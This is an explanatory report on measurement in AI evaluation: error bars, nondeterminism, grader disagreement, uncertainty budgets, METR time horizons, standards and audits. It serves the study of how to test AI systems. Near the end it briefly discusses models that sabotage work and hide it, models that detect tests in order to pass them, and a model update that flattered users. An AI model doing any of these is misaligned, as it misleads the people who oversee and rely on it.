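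Whether the error bar should include differences between questions depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. In the example, only the 48 inconsistent questions make benchmark accuracy uncertain, so its standard error is √(0.06/200), or 1.7 points, with one run and 0.8 points with five. The choice of questions adds uncertainty to generalised accuracy, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

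Safety claims usually depend on generalised accuracy, meaning accuracy on all similar questions. The formula for the confidence interval treats the benchmark as a random sample of those questions, but nobody has a complete list to sample from. If the benchmark's makers took all their questions from one textbook, the interval is weak evidence of accuracy on questions from other sources.

### NIST's statistical models

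NIST AI 800-3 suggests that testers make more use of generalised linear mixed models, a standard statistical tool in other fields. In a simple version, the chance p that an AI model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The analyst estimates the abilities and difficulties together from many models' answers. NIST applied this method to 22 language models and three benchmarks and often got narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averaging gives.

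The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across questions. Analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data, and the checks can also reveal problems in the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or the questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models.

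The method also separates inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. In the table test, they were more consistent when answering the same question repeatedly, but their performance varied more between questions. A tester who can afford more answers would therefore gain relatively more from adding new questions to the table test and from repeating existing questions in the logic test.

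### Related questions and paired comparisons

The standard error formula assumes that each question provides independent information. Many benchmarks break this assumption by including several questions about the same passage or several versions of one problem. A model that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong.

If the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, and the correlation between answers in the same group is 0.5, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The standard error rises from 2.8 to 4.9 points, the same as for a test with 67 independent questions. Asking the same 200 questions in nine languages would likewise produce 1,800 answers, but much less information than 1,800 unrelated questions.

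Testers can compare two models more precisely by giving them the same questions, provided the models tend to get the same ones right. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 75%. If they had answered separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 4.2 points, and a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. Now suppose they answered the same 200 questions, and both got 145 right, both got 35 wrong, A alone got 15 right, and B alone got 5 right. The 180 questions on which they agree don't help show which model is better. When testers calculate the standard error from the difference on each question, it falls to 2.2 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 points.

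Pairing also reduces the number of questions testers need. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, they would need about 1,100 questions per model if each model answered a separate set, but only about 300 shared questions if the models disagreed as often as in the example. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take about 2,000 shared questions at the same rate of disagreement. Many benchmarks are much smaller than that, so, like a small uplift study, they could easily miss a modest increase in a dangerous capability.

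### Why a model can give two answers to the same prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely one, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

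Setting a model's temperature to zero often doesn't make its results repeatable in practice. Rabanser and colleagues did this for every model that allowed it, and agents still succeeded on some attempts at the same task and failed on others. They list several causes other than random sampling, including rounding in arithmetic and the number of requests a server handles at once.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result to 100. Adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model needs billions of additions for every token.

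The order of additions changes because servers process many users' requests together in a batch to make full use of their chips. The software splits long sums into pieces that different parts of a chip can add at the same time, and the fastest way to split them depends on the size of the batch. For the same prompt, the software may therefore add the numbers in a different order when the server is busy.

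The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't matter. But if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer can be very different. If the model is working as an agent, that word may be part of a command, and the files it is working on can then differ too.

Engineers can write software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, though it usually runs somewhat slower. Testers can use it if they run a model on their own machines, but they cannot make a company use it. Perfectly repeatable answers are also not always more informative. If a product runs at a higher temperature, testing it at temperature zero hides some of the variation its users will see. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their results may make agents look more reliable than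 they are in ordinary use.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Inconsistency makes measurement harder, and it also matters to users. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt, while another always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both score 80% on average. If each task has to be completed five times in a row, the first agent succeeds on about 33% of tasks (0.8^5) and the second on 80%. Users can also learn which tasks not to give the second agent.

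Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy. For each task, they calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

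Consistency was low for all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. That score combines consistency, robustness to changes in the test, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success.

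The agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of data. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, although the newest models were generally somewhat better at this. A test with one fixed wording can therefore overstate how well an agent will handle requests from real users.

The evidence that agents are inconsistent is strong, but the size of the reliability trend depends on scoring choices. Rabanser and colleagues weighted the three parts of the overall score equally and used only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each. Five runs also give a coarse measure of consistency, since a single failure lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36. Five runs are far too few to assess rare and serious mistakes, because five clean attempts at a task still allow a true failure rate of up to 45%, by the calculation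 behind the 3/n rule.

### Prompts, tools and computing budgets

Testers choose many settings that have no single correct value. In the 2024 pilot, the three institutes also gave Llama 3.1 a reading test, SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that the text does not answer. Each institute deliberately wrote its own prompts. The British institute used basic instructions and no examples, and got an F1 score of 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean institute added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute gave no examples, but it spent longer refining detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. It got 82.7.

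The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports margins of error of 0.4 points or less for the British and American scores, so random variation cannot explain the gap between them. But the institutes changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much of the gap came from the reasoning and how much from the instructions. All three scores may be right for the prompts that produced them, and which is most useful depends on whether the claim is about capability or ordinary use.

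The hacking tests in the third exercise are more informative about individual settings. Two prompts with extra advice on how to reason lowered Model E's success rate on InterCode from 67.5% to between 62% and 63%, and one of them lowered Model F's from 56.5% to 50.8%. But when Seah and colleagues analysed all the settings together, they found no significant effect of the prompt. Their intervals were wide, so this is weak evidence that prompts don't matter.

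As temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed little. (Seah and colleagues attribute the fall to Model F in their summary of findings, but to Model E throughout their detailed results.) They suggest that Model F was less sensitive because other settings prevented it from choosing very unlikely tokens. In the other part of the exercise, Korean testers varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for an agent facing fraud and privacy tasks and found no significant effect. A temperature that works well for one model and test may therefore work badly for another.

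Removing a tool made less difference than the testers had expected, because the models used other methods to do the same work. For example, without the tool for running Python programs, they started Python from the command line. Their success rates fell slightly, but on InterCode Model E used roughly 13 times as many tokens and Model F roughly 120 times as many. With a lower token limit, removing the tool could have reduced their scores much more.

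The standard budget was 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and Model E used it up in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. When the testers doubled the budget, the model solved almost no additional tasks because it kept repeating plans that had already failed. This result may not apply to stronger models. Models E and F solved only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks, and a model that uses its tokens more productively could gain much more from a larger budget. Seah and colleagues recommend finding the point at which extra tokens stop helping a comparable model, and setting the limit above it.

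Faults in the test also lowered scores. The instructions for one InterCode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py". Another task needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it ten times out of ten. Repeating that task gives consistent results that don't measure hacking ability. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's, although some of the tasks could still be solved another way.

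If testers try 20 prompts and report the best result on the same questions, part of that score is luck. *Best Practice*, a guide from the same network under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to adjust settings such as the prompt on one set of questions and report results on another. It suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for the final test as a starting point. Using separate questions removes the bias but makes the result less precise. If testers keep 50 of a benchmark's 200 questions for the final test, the standard error of a score of 80% doubles to 5.7 points.

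### Graders disagree too

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful requires judgment. Testers often use another language model as the judge because it is cheap and fast. In the multilingual exercise, the judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese.

The human graders and the judge disagreed mostly because some answers opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge often accepted these. For one of the two models, the Japanese team compared verdicts on 400 answers. Human graders found 81 unacceptable. The judge flagged only 41 of these and no others, so the measured rate of unacceptable answers was 20% with human graders and 10% with the judge. A larger test would not remove this error, because the judge would keep missing the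 same kind of answer.

The Japanese graders could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have pulled them towards agreement. In the third exercise, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet. Disagreement was higher, at 15% to 36% for one judge and 23% to 41% for the other, depending on the language. The tasks had also changed, so the new procedure may not explain the increase. An agent's run is harder to grade than a single answer. For example, some agents started on a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. Humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

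The two judges were usually more lenient than human graders, but both were stricter than them in Mandarin Chinese. When a judge's bias varies by language, a difference in scores between languages can come from the judge rather than the agent. Human graders are also an imperfect standard, because they disagreed with one another about, for instance, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

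Testers can reduce these errors by writing clearer criteria and having people grade a random sample of the same answers. If the judge finds a rate of 10% over the whole test, and people find a rate 10 percentage points higher than the judge's on the sample, a corrected estimate is 20%. The final interval should include the error from using a sample. Testers also have to estimate the correction separately for each model and language, because the judge's mistakes differ between them.

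### Variation within and between laboratories

When one laboratory repeats its own test, its prompts, scoring program and judge stay the same, so their effects don't appear in the spread of its results. They appear only when another laboratory makes its own choices, so a test can have good repeatability and poor reproducibility. If the variation within laboratories is independent of the variation between them, the two variances add:

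total variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance.

Suppose repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the long-run averages of different laboratories have a standard deviation of 5 points. The total standard deviation of a single run is √(2² + 5²) = √29, or about 5.4 points. If one laboratory averages 100 runs, the within-laboratory standard deviation falls from 2 points to 0.2, but the total is still 5.0. Averaging one run from each of five laboratories reduces the total to √(29/5), or about 2.4 points.

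The 2024 pilot shows that one laboratory's error bar can understate how much scores vary between laboratories. On GSM8K, the American and British institutes gave margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points. The standard deviation of the three institutes' scores was 3.4 points before they debugged their code and 0.9 points afterwards. Three laboratories are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, but 3.4 points is several times larger than either margin.

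Agreement between laboratories is a kind of precision and does not guarantee accuracy. The institutes' agreement after debugging is good evidence that they had found the cause of their disagreement, but weaker evidence that the score is right, because by then they had compared methods and knew one another's results.

### What testers need to record

To repeat a measurement, another team needs to know everything that could have changed the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to record the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, and the settings for generating and scoring answers. For agents, the record also has to include the tools, the test environment and the token budget. If a model graded the answers, its version and instructions matter as much as those of the model under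 test.

The guide also recommends that testers keep full logs of the models' inputs and outputs, and mark which runs were trials and which were final. With the logs, another team can rescore the old answers even if it cannot generate new ones. The institutes in the pilot found their scoring differences this way.

Results can also depend on which company serves the model, even when the public weights are the same. One company may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, or limit how much text the model can read at once. Mistakes in the serving software can also make a model worse without causing a visible error. The guide advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps. This is a sensible way to find faults, but if testers look for mistakes only when their results differ from the developer's, their final results will tend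 to be biased toward the developer's scores.

Even a complete record may not be enough to reproduce a result from a commercial model, because the same product name can refer to different weights from one month to the next. Some developers offer dated versions, which should keep the weights fixed, but they may still change the filters, hidden instructions or server software around them. Outsiders can look for such changes by running the same test regularly. In the earlier example of 200 questions with five runs each, benchmark accuracy had a standard error of 0.8 points. A fall from 80% to 74% on the same questions would be more than five times the standard error of the difference, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation, although the testers would not know what had changed.

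When a developer retires a version of a model without releasing its weights, nobody outside the company can run it again. Outside researchers had only days to test the GPT-4o update that flattered users before OpenAI began withdrawing it. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with public weights and run it years later, although new chips and software may still change some answers. An outsider with the test logs from a retired commercial model can check whether the testers scored the recorded answers correctly, but cannot find out how often the model would have answered differently if tested again.

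## What could measurement standards add?

When two laboratories get different weights for the same object, they can check their scales against a reference that both accept. AI testers who disagree can compare code and logs, as the safety institutes did over GSM8K, but they have no outside reference for deciding whose score is right. Metrologists have spent about 150 years building a system of such references for physical quantities. AI testers could copy some of that system now, but the rest requires a unit for whatever the tests measure, and it is unclear whether one is possible.

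### How a weighing earns trust

A gram means the same thing on every kitchen scale because governments agree on its definition. Until 2019 they defined the kilogram as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies diverged by about 50 millionths of a gram, and nobody could tell which had changed. The current definition uses a constant of nature, so any well-equipped laboratory can apply it without access to a particular object.

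A chain of comparisons links a kitchen scale to the definition of the kilogram. A national metrology institute uses the definition to set the values of its reference weights. A calibration laboratory compares its weights with the institute's, and the manufacturer compares its scales with the laboratory's weights. Each comparison is a calibration, which records how far an instrument's readings are from known values and how uncertain that difference is. The documented chain gives the scale's readings traceability.

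Measuring some quantities requires a reference material, a sample whose properties a trusted laboratory has already measured. NIST, the American metrology institute, sells peanut butter with known amounts of nutrients. A food laboratory can test the peanut butter first, and if it gets the wrong answer, it knows not to trust its results for other foods.

Laboratories also measure the same object independently and compare results. Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, which covers staff competence, impartiality, methods, equipment, traceability and measurement uncertainty. Accreditation applies to particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to weigh gold must be assessed separately before it is accredited to test paint.

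| Support for a weighing | AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A scale on which results from different tests mean the same thing | Not yet; METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt |
| Reference material | A fixed model with an agreed score on a given test | Suitable models exist, but there is no established system for certifying their scores |
| Calibration | Running the reference model before testing a new one; checking automated judges against people | Guidance asks for the check on judges |
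| Traceability | A documented chain from a score back to the reference | Testers can record versions and settings, but the chain has no reference at the end |
| Uncertainty budget | A list of all the sources of error and their sizes | Usually partial, and often missing |
| Comparison between laboratories | Several institutes running the same test on the same model | Yes, on a small scale |
| Accreditation | An assessment of a laboratory's competence to run a particular AI test | ISO/IEC 17025 could cover a fixed test |

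A model with public weights is the obvious candidate for a reference material, because anyone can keep an exact copy. If several laboratories agreed that it scores 72% on a test, give or take 1 point, a new laboratory that got 66% would know something was wrong with its set-up. At present, testers who follow the guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science may check their early results against the developer's scores, so the reference value comes from the company being tested.

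A reference model would not catch every fault. If it writes short answers, it will get its usual score even when the testing software cuts off long ones. A newer model that reasons at length could then lose points without the check revealing the fault. Medical laboratories have a similar problem when a reference sample behaves differently in their machines from real blood. Testers would therefore need several reference models and would have to replace them as the models under test changed.

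To check a test of propensities, a laboratory could train a reference model to misbehave at a known rate. If the model sabotages its work in 20 runs out of 100 and the test detects 14 of them, the test's detection rate for that kind of sabotage is 70%. The rate may be lower for a model whose tendency to sabotage arose without deliberate training and is better hidden.

### An uncertainty budget for a test score

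An uncertainty budget lists everything that could move a result and estimates the size of each effect. The standard method comes from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which metrologists call the GUM. If the contributions are independent and each shifts the result directly, the rule for combining them is

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …),

where each u is a standard uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation.

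In the earlier example, a model scored 80% on 200 questions, and the choice of questions contributed 2.8 percentage points. Suppose the grader contributes another 2.0 points and the choice of prompt and software 4.0 points. These last two figures are invented. The combined uncertainty is

√(2.8² + 2.0² + 4.0²) = √27.84 ≈ 5.3 points.

Doubling it gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, here 80% plus or minus 10.6 points, or about 69% to 91%. An error bar based only on the choice of questions would have been plus or minus 5.5 points, about half as wide.

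The budget also helps testers decide where to spend money. Quadrupling the number of questions, which means writing 600 more, would halve the first contribution and reduce the total from 5.3 to 4.7 points. Halving the contribution from prompts and software would reduce the total to 4.0. In this example, most of the variance comes from prompts and software, so writing more questions would be a poor use of the money.

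Under the GUM, uncertainty estimates can come from repeated measurements or from other knowledge, such as a manufacturer's specification or an expert's judgement. A tester without access to other laboratories could therefore include an informed guess for software differences in the uncertainty budget, provided the report explained its basis. This is better than omitting them, which amounts to assuming they add no uncertainty.

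The simple rule fails when errors are related. If a prompt that produces longer answers also makes the judge more lenient, the grader and prompt contributions move together. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the rule gains an extra term of 2 × 0.5 × 2.0 × 4.0 = 8, and the total rises to 6.0 points. Testers also have to correct known biases, such as a lenient judge's, before they combine the contributions.

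A tester can also shrink the range by narrowing the claim. If the measurand is the model's score with one specified prompt and one version of the software, the uncertainty budget no longer includes differences between prompts and software. The range falls to about plus or minus 6.9 points, even though the measurement is no more careful. Both ranges are legitimate, but only the wider one supports a claim about how the model would do in another competent laboratory. Neither covers construct validity, so a regulator who wants to know whether the model helps novices has to assess that separately.

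### Can ability have a unit?

A number's scale determines what people can do with it. An ordinal scale only ranks things. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same size as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Mass has a ratio scale, with a true zero, so 2 kg is twice as much as 1 kg.

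Perrier proposes a measurement theory for AI that would specify when each kind of number is appropriate for a property. It draws on the representational theory of measurement, in which one starts with comparisons between things and checks whether numbers can reproduce them. For capability, the comparison might be "is at least as capable as". Systems can be ranked this way only if, whenever A is at least as capable as B and B is at least as capable as C, A is also at least as capable as C.

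This condition can fail for AI. Suppose three models take three tests and rank A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. If "more capable" means better on most of the tests, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Giving each model a single score can't represent that cycle. Averaging the tests would give a ranking, but it would depend on the weight given to each test.

Perrier expects different parts of an AI system to need different methods. Physical metrology suits computing hardware, while traits such as a tendency to scheme may be more like the personality traits that psychologists infer from questionnaires. The proposal outlines a research programme but does not supply a working scale for any risk.

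Item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who sat different exams, could help put results from different AI tests on a common scale. NIST's statistical models use its simplest version, in which the log odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Two tests can share a scale if they have some questions in common. If the shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.5 on the first test's scale and −0.3 on the second's, adding 0.8 to every ability from the second test puts both sets of AI models on the first test's scale.

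If the equation fits the data, this is an interval scale. Each one-unit increase in ability multiplies a model's odds of success on every question by 2.7, whatever its starting ability. But the equation requires questions to have the same relative difficulty for every model. This condition fails if one model has memorised the shared questions, or if one model is good at chemistry and bad at programming while another is the reverse. Even when the scale works, its unit has no meaning outside the tests, so an insurer would learn nothing from knowing that a model has an ability of 3 units.

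### METR's time horizon

METR tries to solve that last problem by expressing ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. The model itself usually takes much less time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who took one hour and four hours, that is two hours. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A simple form of the curve is

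p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the 50% horizon and b how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 8 hours and b = 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of the same length. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

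*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon of the best public models was about an hour in March 2025 and had since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a program can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

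Longer horizons are also harder to measure. A task that takes a professional several days is expensive to time, and METR would like several people to attempt it. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, the strongest models had nearly saturated that set, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact figure literally.

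Some of the most important work is hard to score. METR has added tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations and grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models graded the arguments less well than people did, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations clearly useful. Such tasks need human graders, who are slower than a program and disagree with one another. Leaving the tasks out would make the measurement more consistent but would probably exaggerate how well models do research.

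### Is a human hour a good unit?

Hours have a ratio scale, and a stopwatch is traceable to the definition of the second, but hours are a less reliable measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming, as METR does, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Beyond that, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons are good for ranking models, but equal proportional increases in horizon do not always represent equal gains in ability.

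The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. For its January update, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and random variation, and most of the new estimates fell within the old, wide intervals. Still, a 55% increase like GPT-5's would be unacceptable if it came from replacing the reference weights used to measure mass.

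The people who set the human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, recalculated the horizons with uncertainty about human times included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same.

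The estimated growth rate is more sensitive to other changes. METR's new task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR may also have used stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. This would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and so make recent growth look too slow. The evidence for rapid growth is strong, but the doubling time is less certain, and the estimated horizon for any single model could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

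An hour on METR's tasks may also differ from an hour of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, predicted from other benchmark scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's AI use. For the same models at 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

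Naam concludes that the benchmark-based charts are badly misleading about current abilities. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times are new to them, like a freelancer in the first week of a contract. Staff at an AI company give models messier work that depends on knowing the project. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of an experienced professional's job. Naam's comparison also relies on converted scores, which adds uncertainty, but a gap this large is still a good reason not to read "27 hours" as 27 hours of any office work.

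### What the current documents ask for

Several official documents describe good practice for AI testing, but they mostly cover how to run and report tests. NIST AI 800-2, for example, is voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. It appeared as a draft for public comment in January 2026, and the International Network still cited that draft in its own guide in July.

The International Network wrote its guide for third-party testers, who often use tests that other people built. It recommends that they write down why they are testing and what they mean to measure before they start, and that they number each version of a test so readers can trace a score to the version that produced it. The guide also describes it as best practice to preregister, which means documenting and approving the test plan before starting work on the model.

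The guide says a fair comparison should grade every model the same way but can use different prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. A tester comparing products as customers use them might keep the prompt fixed, while a tester looking for dangerous capabilities might tune it for each model.

The guide excludes much of what matters for risk, including red teaming, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents. It also doesn't specify which steps testers with small budgets should put first. An auditor could use it as a checklist but would struggle to judge from it whether an evaluation was good enough.

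The EU's requirements are broader and less specific. Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same three criteria before the Code existed. It defined reproducibility narrowly, as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, so a developer could meet that definition without anyone building an independent version of the test.

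They also proposed a fourth criterion, portability, which means that other institutions can easily run the test on their own machines. METR's change of software in January provides a small check of this. It moved from Vivaria, a program it had built, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. When METR ran five models on its old tasks in both programs, two models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models got almost identical horizons in both. For o3, they were 116 and 119 minutes. The test was therefore fairly portable, but METR could know this only because it had run both programs.

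International standards bodies are also working on AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certificate shows that a company has a management system, not that its test scores are accurate. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards to support the AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring. They address particular applications more than the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models.

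Some national metrology institutes also study AI. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) researches how to state the uncertainty of machine-learning results. France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) tests AI systems, certifies companies' development processes and belongs to INESIA, the French government's institute for evaluating AI. NIST houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Keller and colleagues, who work at the center, still list as open questions how testers should identify and quantify sources of uncertainty and how to combine the results of different evaluations. The institutes have long experience with both problems in physics and chemistry, but they cannot calibrate an AI test until someone has defined what it should measure.

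### Would better measurement allow smaller safety margins?

The first *Singapore Consensus* argued that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins. Aircraft engineering offers some support for this. Airliner designers make the structure strong enough for 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service. They can keep the margin that small partly because they know their materials well and can load a test wing until it breaks.

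The same reasoning applies to a test score. Suppose a developer must not release a model without extra safeguards if its true score on a hacking test is 60% or more. To be 95% confident that the true score is below 60%, the developer needs a measured score at least 1.645 times the standard uncertainty below that limit. The budget above gives a standard uncertainty of 5.3 points, so the margin is 8.7 points and the measured score must be below about 51%. If better methods reduced the uncertainty to 2 points, the margin would shrink to 3.3 points and a score below about 57% would be enough.

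But the threshold is also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to an unacceptable risk. Suppose this adds an independent uncertainty of 10 points, another invented figure. The combined uncertainty is then √(5.3² + 10²) = 11.3 points, and the margin is 18.6 points. Reducing the measurement uncertainty from 5.3 to 2 points lowers the margin only to 16.8, because most of it covers doubt about what the score means, which more precise scores don't reduce. SaferAI's experts gave estimates from 33% to 60% for the same hacking ability, so the doubt can easily be this large.

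Good metrology may increase margins at first. If a developer's error bar covers only the choice of questions, working out a full uncertainty budget would make it about twice as wide. The Consensus is right that better measurement can eventually justify smaller margins, but the larger reductions would come from better evidence on how scores relate to harm.

### The case against standardising early

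The most obvious drawback of standards is that tests become outdated. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, found it unreliable for the strongest models by May, and reported results on harder tasks in November. International standards commonly take years to write. If a standard had fixed METR's original 170 tasks, companies would have had to use a test that could no longer measure their best models. Paskov and Berglund's group warns that overly rigid standards could hold back the science of evaluation and even do harm.

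A fixed test is also easier to game. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Something similar could happen with AI without the developer intending it. If a model must pass a standard test before release, the company's engineers will keep the versions that pass, and some of those may pass because they detect the test. Keeping the questions secret helps, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is any good.

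The most serious objection is that a standard can make a weak test look official. Laboratories could agree closely on a deception score, state its uncertainty and earn accreditation for measuring it, even if the score had little to do with whether a model deceives people in real use. Accreditation would confirm that they had followed the method competently, but readers could easily think it confirmed that the method measures deception. Tests that a program can score are also more likely to become standard, because they are the cheapest to repeat. The International Network's guide warns that automation can favour whatever is easy for a machine to score over what people want to know.

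These objections are strong against standardising the tests themselves, but much weaker against common rules for reporting. A requirement to state the measurand, publish an uncertainty budget and keep the logs would still apply after a benchmark went out of date. The GUM similarly provides rules for expressing uncertainty without specifying what laboratories should measure. Such rules would also make weak tests easier to recognise, since developers would have to state what their scores were supposed to show.

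Tests can then change while old and new results stay comparable, if testers run some models on both versions, much as statisticians do when they update the basket of goods in a price index. METR did this in January but could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Keeping a few public-weight models as permanent references would avoid that problem. Paskov and Berglund's group proposes that the EU have a panel of independent researchers update its evaluation standards. The panel would need access to developers' unpublished results to notice when a test had stopped working, since they usually see this first.

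## What does a third-party audit examine, and when is one required?

Rules for reporting test results are only useful if somebody checks that developers follow them. A third-party auditor can check compliance using evidence that the developer has not published.

An auditor compares what a developer built and did with a claim or a rule, then issues a conclusion with a stated level of confidence, whereas a tester measures something about a model and reports the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific statement is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means analysing the developer's systems and practices, which the auditor then compares with relevant standards. The paper proposes these audits for frontier developers,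 meaning companies whose general-purpose systems are at most about a year behind the best.

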